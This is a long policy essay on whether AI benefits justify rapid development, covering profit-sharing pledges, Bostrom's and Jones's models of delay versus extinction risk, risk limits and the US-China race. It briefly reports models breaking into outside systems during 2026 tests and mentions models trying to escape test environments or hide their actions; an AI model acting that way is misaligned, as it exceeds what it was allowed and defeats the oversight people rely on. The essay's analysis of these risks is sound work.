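Whether these facts justify the build-out depends on the moral standard used, and Altman's phrase "everyone can have an excellent life" fits more than one. Utilitarians want the greatest total welfare. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed the difference principle, under which social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they most benefit the least advantaged. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters is that everyone has enough, however large the gaps above that level.

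In a hypothetical society, half the people earn $20,000 and half earn $100,000. A fast build-out with no sharing leaves the poorer half at $20,000 and raises the richer half to $160,000. A slower build-out with a guaranteed share raises them to $28,000 and $120,000. The fast plan yields more money in total. The slower plan is better by Rawls's principle, because the poorer half earns more under it, and by a sufficiency standard with a minimum of $25,000, which only the slower plan meets for everyone.

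Utilitarians compare plans by total welfare, and an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, as is commonly assumed, the slower plan also produces slightly more total welfare. The fast plan produces more if it raises the richer group's income to $170,000. A utilitarian can therefore support rapid, unequal growth, but only after comparing its size with what the poor give up, and a forecast of higher GDP isn't enough to make that comparison.

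Rawls also ranks equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity above the difference principle. On his view, higher incomes for the poor could not justify giving a developer political power over other people. But he applied the difference principle within a single society, while OpenAI says that AGI should benefit all of humanity. A payment to American citizens could satisfy Rawls's principle and still fail OpenAI's standard. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's policy paper mostly concerns the United States, though the paper says that the solutions "must ultimately be global".

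Read literally, Altman's wish is a sufficiency standard with a very high minimum. This is a demanding promise, because average growth does not fulfil it as long as anyone remains below that minimum.

### Who could make a company share

A promise to share is worth more if someone outside the company can enforce it, as OpenAI's history shows. When OpenAI began taking outside investment through a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead took an equity stake of about 26 per cent at the time.

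The stake gives the public a stronger claim than a slogan does, because state attorneys general can act against a charity that misuses its assets. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both negotiated terms before the restructuring. But they can't order the foundation to fund any particular charitable cause. Its early spending is also relatively small. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) reports a $1 billion commitment, less than one per cent of the stake's value at the restructuring.

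Anthropic's pledge is harder to enforce. KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* (2026) reports that the company said in October 2026 it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The fund is a limited-liability company inside Anthropic. An American private foundation has to distribute at least 5 per cent of its endowment each year, or $4 billion on a stake worth about $80 billion. A limited-liability company has no such duty and discloses less, though it can do things a charity can't, such as paying individuals directly. Anthropic has not yet said who will benefit. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press, in a story that Boston 25 News ran, that Anthropic was announcing an intention to act later more than it was acting now.

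The intended beneficiaries would have little recourse if that intention changed. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The trust could replace directors who neglected the public, a safeguard most companies lack. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which lets shareholders with large enough holdings, though not the public, sue if the company neglects its public purpose.

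*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, proposes that developers sign a contract now to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits they make later. In one illustrative schedule, a company gives away nothing on annual profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. World output exceeds $110 trillion, so payments would begin at about $110 billion of annual profit, and the 20 per cent rate would start at about $1.1 trillion.

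Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would owe anything today, since both are losing money. A company might agree to sign now because the clause costs nothing yet and nobody knows who will win. The clause is weak because usually only the parties to a contract, or beneficiaries it expressly names, can sue to enforce it, and a very rich company could move its profits to an affiliate that never signed.

Legislatures can impose taxes without the agreement of those taxed. According to *OpenAI unveils new deal blueprint for superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI's paper suggests a levy on companies that replace workers with automated systems, and a shift from payroll taxes towards taxes on capital gains and corporate income. Courts and tax authorities can enforce these taxes. But a tax on profits raises nothing from a developer that makes losses, and a levy on automation discourages the adoption that growth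 depends on. People abroad would receive nothing unless the legislature chose to send them money.

A public wealth fund holds shares, so it doesn't have to wait for profits. OpenAI's paper proposes one that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that Altman had floated the idea that leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their equity to US sovereign funds. President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have both shown interest in public stakes, as PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) notes.

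If Congress required the transfer, the government would own the shares outright and could defend its rights in court. But it would also own part of the companies it regulates. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests that developers may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things. Officials who delayed a dangerous model would also lower the value of the public's shares. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, who raises a similar worry about military suppliers. He asks who would get the contract if the Pentagon owned stock in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price.

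### What a 5 per cent stake is worth

A public stake worth billions can still be small per person. Suppose the public received 5 per cent of OpenAI and of Anthropic. Anthropic's market value was roughly $1.63 trillion on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* (2026). OpenAI's latest valuation was reportedly $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Together the companies are worth $2.88 trillion, and 5 per cent of that is about $144 billion. This is about $420 each for some 342 million US residents, or about $18 each for the world's 8.2 billion people.

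Both valuations need checking. OpenAI's comes from a private funding round, and The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written statement from OpenAI confirming it. OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic's shares trade publicly, but their price swings widely. They traded at $73.85 on 25 November and $122.18 eight days later. At the lower price, the combined public stake would have been worth about $112 billion, or $330 per American.

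Even the number of Anthropic shares is uncertain. The market value reported by CNA implies about 13.3 billion shares. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports a value of $1.75 trillion at a closing price of $97.17, which implies 18 billion. The larger count presumably includes options and other rights that may turn into shares. On that count, the public's 5 per cent of both companies would have been worth about $172 billion on 3 December, or $500 per American. A law that grants the public 5 per cent therefore has to specify which count applies.

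These are also one-off sums. A fund meant to last might pay out 4 per cent a year, which would give each American about $17 annually and each person on earth about 70 cents. Even if the public owned both companies entirely, the same payout rate would give each American only about $340 a year.

A stake in more companies would help. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value a 5 per cent stake in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI at about $800 billion, or some $2,300 per American. They object that Altman's fund would run out. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while the price rose by 10 per cent annually, it would collect $1.4 trillion over a decade, well short of the extra $2.6 trillion they say Social Security will need by 2032. That is a severe test for a fund meant to share AI's gains, not to balance the federal budget.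 Assuming 10 per cent annual growth is also less cautious than they suggest, because the shares are already so expensive. Their comparison with Norway is more persuasive. Norway's permanent fund holds $2.2 trillion for a population less than 2 per cent of America's, or over $300,000 per Norwegian.

Share prices already reflect the profits investors expect. So if AI is going to make everyone prosperous, either investors have badly underestimated the two companies or most of the benefit will reach people in other ways, mainly as cheaper and better goods. Historical evidence supports the second possibility. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created for society.

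This helps Altman's argument, since it suggests that cheap access matters more than dividends. But prices fell in the past largely because competitors copied innovations and undercut the innovators. Altman contrasts power held by a few companies with wide access for users, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* (2026) points out that he doesn't offer many competing providers as an alternative. A developer that appeals to prosperity and also wants few rivals has to explain what would keep its prices low.

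### Measuring and securing the public's share

A company that justifies its spending by shared prosperity should publish figures that could show the prosperity is not being shared. The useful ones are the price of a fixed capability over time, the gap between free and paid versions, and use by country and income band, with bands narrow enough to separate a cleaner in Lagos from an accountant in Leeds. OpenAI says it regularly publishes data on how workers and employers use its tools, and it supports workforce transparency measures. But a company that chooses its own measures can choose flattering ones, as the $100,000 threshold shows. National statistical agencies should set the definitions and collect their own figures on pay, hiring by age and labour's share of income.

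Legislators should also decide in advance what would count as failure. For example, a law could automatically impose a tax or a compulsory transfer of shares if AI companies' profits pass a set level while the real pay of the bottom half of earners has not risen for three years. A developer that is confident in its forecast gives up little by accepting such a rule, because it would not be triggered if the forecast came true.

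Harvey (2026), in *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*, welcomes the principles as a standard to measure OpenAI against, but doubts that the institution that wrote them should also enforce them. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's fund. A share becomes enforceable when it is held by trustees the company can't dismiss, the law sets a minimum payout, and the beneficiaries or a public official can sue over a missed payment. Those trustees should be independent of the agency that tests models, so that nobody has to weigh a safety decision against the value of the fund. If the developer claims to act for humanity, part of the payout has to go to other countries.

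Owning shares in AI companies would not give the public control over what they build. In 2025 the US government bought about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion but received no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). If the public owned 5 per cent of every frontier developer, it would still need separate legal powers to inspect their models and to stop a dangerous one.

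## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe

An appeal to prosperity supports building AI fast only if waiting does serious harm. The most serious harm attributed to waiting is death. People die every day of diseases that more capable AI might help cure, and if a slowdown postpones the cures, some people will die because of it. Existential risk, the chance that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, counts against building it fast.

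Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, favours acceleration because of what he expects AI to do for people alive today, mainly through faster medical progress and greater wealth. He gives little weight to effects over billions of years, since nobody can predict them, and he points out that nobody decides about housing or war on that basis. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die in the meantime whom faster medical progress might have saved. He still supports acceleration because he believes that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would not reduce that risk much.

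In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also argues from the interests of people now alive, but without assuming that the risk is low. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch of superintelligence they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do now, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that AI kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is the case for any x below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

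These limits compare launching now with never launching, and few people want the second. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban, seem on Bostrom's reading to want superintelligence eventually. The practical choice is about when. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes, and the best time to launch is when another year of work would no longer make up for another year of deaths. The best wait is

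t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is 9.4 years. If safety work achieves nothing, the model recommends launching at once even at a risk of 95 per cent, because waiting gains nothing.

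The short waits depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent a year so that people have 40 years left on average. Only about 0.76 per cent of people actually die each year, because most of the world is far from old age. At that rate, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The 11-year figure is somewhat too long, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, but the best wait would still be many years.

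If safety work speeds up once developers have the finished system to study, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In one of his scenarios, with AGI five years away and a risk of 20 per cent today, the best pause is about nine months. A developer that cites this paper in favour of speed therefore has to accept a pause when its product is most valuable.

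Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic predicted that people would use the surgery metaphor to promote acceleration anyway, even though the calculation leaves out most of the moral problems. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's moral stance all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

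### The break-even sum

We can make the comparison without a model of ageing. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, in a population of some 8.2 billion. If AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to 62 million deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average. Counting only people alive today, the delay would therefore save as many lives as it loses if it cut the risk by 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points.

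This figure is close to a maximum. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6.2 million deaths that AI would have prevented, and the break-even point would fall to 0.076 percentage points. The figure also falls if AI would postpone every death by only ten years. Extinction would take about 40 years from everyone, so the break-even point, measured in years of life, would be about 0.19 percentage points.

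Both of Barnett's conclusions hold on the generous assumption that AI would prevent all deaths. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points far more than justifies a one-year delay, but cutting it by one point does not justify a ten-year delay, which would need a cut of 7.6 points to break even. (His figure of "nearly a billion" deaths is high, since about 620 million people die in a decade at the present rate.) But if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a ten-year delay would break even at 0.76 points, and the trade he rejects would be worth making. His second conclusion therefore depends on a medical forecast of how much AI would reduce human mortality.

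### If future people count

More than twenty years before his paper on timing, Bostrom reached a very different conclusion by counting people who don't exist yet. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On that basis, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by one in a billion. The paper's estimate of what delay loses seems to favor speed. If humanity could eventually settle the surrounding group of galaxies, each second of delay would lose the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, even on a conservative estimate. But extinction would lose the whole future, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades and lose only a tiny part of it, because the galaxies will last for billions of years.

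Bostrom's 2003 and 2026 papers seem to conflict only because in 2026 he asks what is best for a smaller group of people. He had already written in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people must balance the risk that those people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe.

Barnett rejects the argument from future generations for a different reason. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth without intelligent life, but AI systems that killed everyone would remain and might build their own civilisation and spread through space. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. In his view, it would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive now, but not necessarily an astronomical loss.

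He is right that the 2003 argument doesn't automatically apply to AI, but his objection reduces the value of safety much less than it might seem. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it would be worthless, perhaps because the systems feel nothing. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would then have to reduce the risk of a takeover by one in ten million instead of one in a billion. This is still thousands of times smaller than any figure based on present lives.

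Barnett's doubts about prediction are a stronger objection. If changing the risk by one in ten million is enough to decide the matter, the conclusion depends on whether delay raises or lowers the risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that it could do either. Delay gives people more time to learn how to control AI, but it also prolongs their exposure to other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, that a well-behaved superintelligence could reduce. He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the others, and to raise it if not. Counting future people is therefore a very strong reason to reduce risk, but it supports delay only if delay lowers the total.

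### How much risk extra wealth is worth

Neither Barnett nor Bostrom argues from medicine alone, since both expect AI to make people much richer as well. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much risk that would justify. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g,

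where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States people value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, society should stop when v(c) reaches 10. At 2 per cent it should never start, since 2 per cent times 6 is already more than 10 per cent.

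As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them and another dollar becomes less valuable. Jones uses γ (gamma) to measure how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling people's consumption halves the value of one more dollar. When γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter, and when γ is 3, to an eighth.

The answer depends heavily on γ. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent and a γ of 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk has reached 4 per cent. With a γ of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 per cent.

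Jones admits that the yearly risks are "completely made up". In his second model, he drops them and calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, growth either rises to 10 per cent or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or halves, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

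| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies an extinction risk of only a few per cent, because wealth can improve a life only so much and people in rich countries are already fairly close to that limit. Longer life justifies far more risk because it adds years of life, which are what extinction takes away. Jones finds the results for a γ of 1 unappealing because, at that value or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

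The table therefore implies that the risk of catastrophe a developer can justify depends on the kind of benefit it promises. A developer that promises only prosperity could ask people to accept a risk of perhaps 2 to 5 per cent. To justify 25 per cent or more, it would have to show that AI will greatly lengthen lives, because no forecast of economic growth, however large, would be enough.

Jones also finds that caring more about the future doesn't always favour caution. When he lowers the discount rate, the largest acceptable risk for infinite consumption with a γ of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if the death rate stays the same. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because so many future people would also live longer. This seems to conflict with *Astronomical Waste*, but in Jones's model society must adopt AI immediately or never. He notes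 that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk, and to apply calculations like his only when it can't. For example, if another year's work would cut the risk from 25 per cent to 15, being below the limit at 25 per cent is no reason to go ahead now.

### Does delay buy safety?

The break-even figure is small enough that a modest effect of delay on risk would be decisive, but no one knows how large the effect is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. He therefore asks how productive that research would have to be for a regulator to limit both the risk of losing control of AI and the length of the delay.

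In his main scenario, a developer going at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of human control. The regulator allows a delay of no more than a year. The developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models on the original schedule. Because its computing power keeps growing, it can follow that schedule with a smaller share of its chips and use others for more safety research. The risk falls to 8 per cent even if safety research is not much more productive than the minimum needed to keep both promises. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

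A year's delay that reduces the risk by 67 percentage points achieves almost 90 times the break-even reduction, even if AI would end all deaths. A loss of control need not kill everyone, but the delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if only one in fifty of the catastrophes it prevented would have killed everyone. However, Gan takes the 75 per cent figure and the productivity of safety research from forecasters' judgements, not from data, so the scenario shows that delay could be extremely beneficial but gives no evidence that it would be.

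In his model, delay alone also doesn't reduce the risk. He separates the danger of using a model of a given capability, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on how much capability increases and not on how quickly. If developers slow down without doing more safety work, people are exposed to the first danger for longer and face just as much of the second. A regulator that ordered a pause and let developers use it to serve more customers would gain very little.

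Barnett doubts that even a well-used pause would help. He argues that aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He adds that recent models follow instructions better than earlier ones and behave ethically in the vast majority of conversations. Much of this is persuasive. When models broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026, developers learned things that theory hadn't taught them. But the same incidents show that good behaviour in ordinary conversations doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Learning from accidents also requires that people survive to fix what went wrong, as they did after plane crashes. It therefore works best while models are too weak to cause an irreversible disaster.

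A badly designed pause could also increase the risk, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it might. For example, work could move to less scrupulous developers or to military programmes that outsiders can't inspect. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden afterwards. Bostrom finds many of these outcomes quite plausible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. A short pause late in development would make some of them less likely, including the move to less scrupulous developers, if the main competitors all observed it. Others would remain, such as governments building a powerful control apparatus to enforce the pause, or repeatedly extending a pause they had meant to be brief.

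### Would speed save lives soon?

Estimates of the harm from delay assume that AI would prevent a large share of deaths. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would do so quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world. Some defenders of acceleration similarly argue that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because the scanners also depended on industries that did not yet exist, including large-scale helium liquefaction.

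A slow medical system postpones the harm from delaying AI but does not reduce it. Suppose that a cure takes ten years to reach patients after AI discovers it. If AI discovers the cure a year later, it also reaches patients a year later, and one more year's patients die without it.

Delay does less harm if something other than AI determines when patients get a treatment. If hospitals and trial capacity would hold up a treatment until 2040 anyway, discovering it in 2031 instead of 2030 makes no difference. Governments could also use a pause to expand trials and manufacturing, so that treatments reached patients faster afterwards. Biologists could keep using existing models during a pause on training stronger ones, so the lives lost to the pause would be the difference between how many scientists could have saved with the stronger models and how many they could save with existing ones. No one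 has measured that difference either, but it must be smaller than the total number of deaths worldwide.

### Risking other people's lives

Even after all this, a calculation that favoured speed would not by itself entitle a developer to go ahead. In Bostrom's analogy, the patient chooses whether to have the operation. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would do wrong even if the operation was likely to prolong the patient's life. A developer that launched superintelligence would be making that choice for eight billion people, almost none of whom have consented. Haggstrom, who is 58, puts this in personal terms in *Full speed ahead*, a response to Bostrom's paper and to one by Amodei. He writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over the AI race, and so over Haggstrom's chances of living to 65. Haggstrom calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

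Unlike a single patient, the public also has conflicting interests. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. If a successful launch would give everyone 20 more years of life, his simple rule implies that someone with 5 years left should accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 80 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 25 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, only the first should favour launching. Adding up their expected years doesn't show that either may impose the choice on the other.

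Calculations of this kind also treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people instinctively see the two as different. Bostrom's simple rule would permit a plan that was certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity so that the survivors could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would think this permissible, even though it would raise average life expectancy.

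Defenders of speed reply that delay also imposes death on people who haven't agreed to it. This is partly true, because a government that stops a developer from building something that would cure cancer does more than stand by. It prevents a rescue that someone else was willing to attempt. Barnett adds that enforcing caution requires coercion, and he prefers a presumption of liberty. Imposing risk on people without their consent also can't always be wrong, since otherwise nobody could drive a car.

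But people accept the risk from other drivers because it is small, because public rules limit it, and because a driver who injures someone can be made to compensate them, whereas a developer that caused extinction could not compensate anyone. Dying patients have a strong claim on other people's money and effort, but they are not usually entitled to have others face a serious risk of death for them. And a presumption of liberty gives much stronger protection to people who risk their own lives than to people who risk everyone's.

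The reply does succeed against anyone who assumes delay is harmless and needs no defence. If lives are at stake either way, whoever chooses should answer to the people who would die, whichever option is taken. A developer is badly placed to choose because it profits from one of the options. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives another reason. In its model, humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher one.

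### Published estimates, outside checks and a limit

A developer that appeals to the cost of delay should publish its own calculation of the risks and benefits. It should state the probability of catastrophe if it goes ahead, the period that probability covers, and how much another six months of safety work would reduce it. It should also state what share of deaths it expects AI to prevent, and by when. Public health agencies should estimate how many more people would die if development paused, so that the regulator also has to defend its caution with numbers.

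Outsiders need to check these estimates, because the people who build a dangerous technology can be badly wrong about it even when they have every reason to get it right. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. The designers expected a 6-megaton explosion but got 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the forms of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout caused many deaths. Assessors would miss an error like this if they checked a developer's arithmetic but accepted its assumptions.

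No one can test an estimate of extinction risk against past cases, but regulators can record how well assessors predict lesser events, such as how often a new model will try to escape its test environment or hide what it is doing. They can then give more weight to the assessors who have been right.

The remaining requirement is a level of risk above which work stops. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests having independent assessors enforce a limit, such as less than 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. The group thinks this is probably the ideal kind of rule, but concedes that it needs preparation and may be hard to carry out competently.

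The example figure of 1 per cent a month is much less strict than it sounds. A company that stayed just under it would create a risk of about 11 per cent in a year. Five such companies, if their risks were independent, would together create a risk of about 45 per cent. In Jones's model, when γ is 2 or 3, doubled life expectancy and infinite wealth would not justify a risk that high. A limit should therefore apply to the total risk from all developers over the whole period of development, and regulators should divide it among them. If prosperity is the only justification, Jones's results suggest a total of no more than a few per cent, and people who count future generations would want a far lower total.

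Developers should not set this level themselves. The 166 experts questioned for the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. *New AI safety treaty paper out* (2025), from the Existential Risk Observatory, proposes a treaty under which countries would pause AI when their AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. This would give the decision to public bodies, but governments would still need to agree beforehand on what "unacceptable" means. Otherwise, each institute would be under pressure to find its own country's models acceptable.

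A regulator should also decide in advance what to do if the limit on risk and the limit on delay conflict. Gan calculates that in his scenario no policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the forecasters' judgements imply. A regulator that has committed to both may discover the conflict only when a rival is catching up and the pressure to continue is greatest. Since a society can recover from a late cure but not from extinction, the limit on risk should take priority. To prevent a pause from becoming permanent by default, as Bostrom fears, the rule that stops the work should also state what evidence would allow it to restart, and set a date by which the regulator must examine that evidence and publish its decision.

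## National security and the race with China

One objection to a limit on risk that binds only American developers is that China may not observe it. If China then built the most powerful AI first, Americans would face less danger from their own companies but would be at the mercy of a foreign government. The US government and Anthropic both make arguments like this, but they disagree about what it means for regulation.

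### Two reasons to stay ahead

One version of the argument holds that regulation would give China the lead in AI. The White House wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". President Trump went further after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, describing efforts to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). A week later he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" He then told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, as The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) reports.

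Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for an American lead by describing two possible futures. In one, the US government has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese Communist Party uses them for repression and hacking, and Chinese companies supply cheap AI to much of the world. Anthropic fears a close race partly because companies would release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to stop them. Unlike Trump, who thinks caution threatens the American lead, Anthropic thinks a lead would make it easier to be cautious.

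Both versions have the same moral premise, that a government should protect its people from domination by a foreign dictatorship. Few people would reject this, and it doesn't depend on Palantir's claim that technology companies owe a duty to the nation. The factual premises are more doubtful:

1. A lead in AI gives a country decisive power over others.
2. The United States can keep its lead.
3. Oversight would slow American developers enough to lose it.
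4. China will not agree to limits.

Anthropic doesn't rely on the third claim. Even if all four are true, they support staying ahead, which a country can do by slowing its rival as well as by going faster.

### Beijing's reply

Chinese officials reject the idea that China is the danger. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its complaint has some basis, because Amodei asked China to help slow AI while asking the US government to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which looks to Beijing like a request to slow down and stay behind.

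Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back other countries' innovation. He also warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure, The Korea Times reports. Chen and Trump each fear the other's country leading in AI, for much the same reasons.

China offers an alternative, which its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, described to the Security Council in September as a "consensus-based global governance framework". This deserves the same scrutiny as the American position. A rule of consensus would let China block measures it disliked. The Conversation says that China leads the United States in AI regulation, having imposed its first major rules in 2021. But many Chinese rules concern political content, and making a chatbot avoid forbidden topics does not make it less likely to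 escape human control.

### How much a lead is worth

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AI would give one country decisive military power only if its capabilities grew too suddenly for rivals to catch up or intervene, and if it could overcome their nuclear deterrents. Nobody can yet settle whether AI could overcome those deterrents. Some analysts fear that it could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence.

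The evidence for smaller advantages is better. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as their monthly average in 2025. A government that had such a model first could have used similar flaws to break into foreign computers. That advantage would be serious, but it would shrink as defenders got similar tools. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects an ongoing contest. A country that falls behind in an ongoing contest can catch up, so falling behind is a weaker reason to risk harm that nobody could recover from.

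### The gap and how China narrows it

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that no lead in AI lasts, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Those percentages, from Stanford's AI Index, compare ratings from users who chose between pairs of answers, so they are a poor measure of skills such as hacking. A lag in months is easier to interpret. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In May Anthropic put the gap at "at least several months", and in July Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be roughly two to three times the average American lead in Epoch's estimate.

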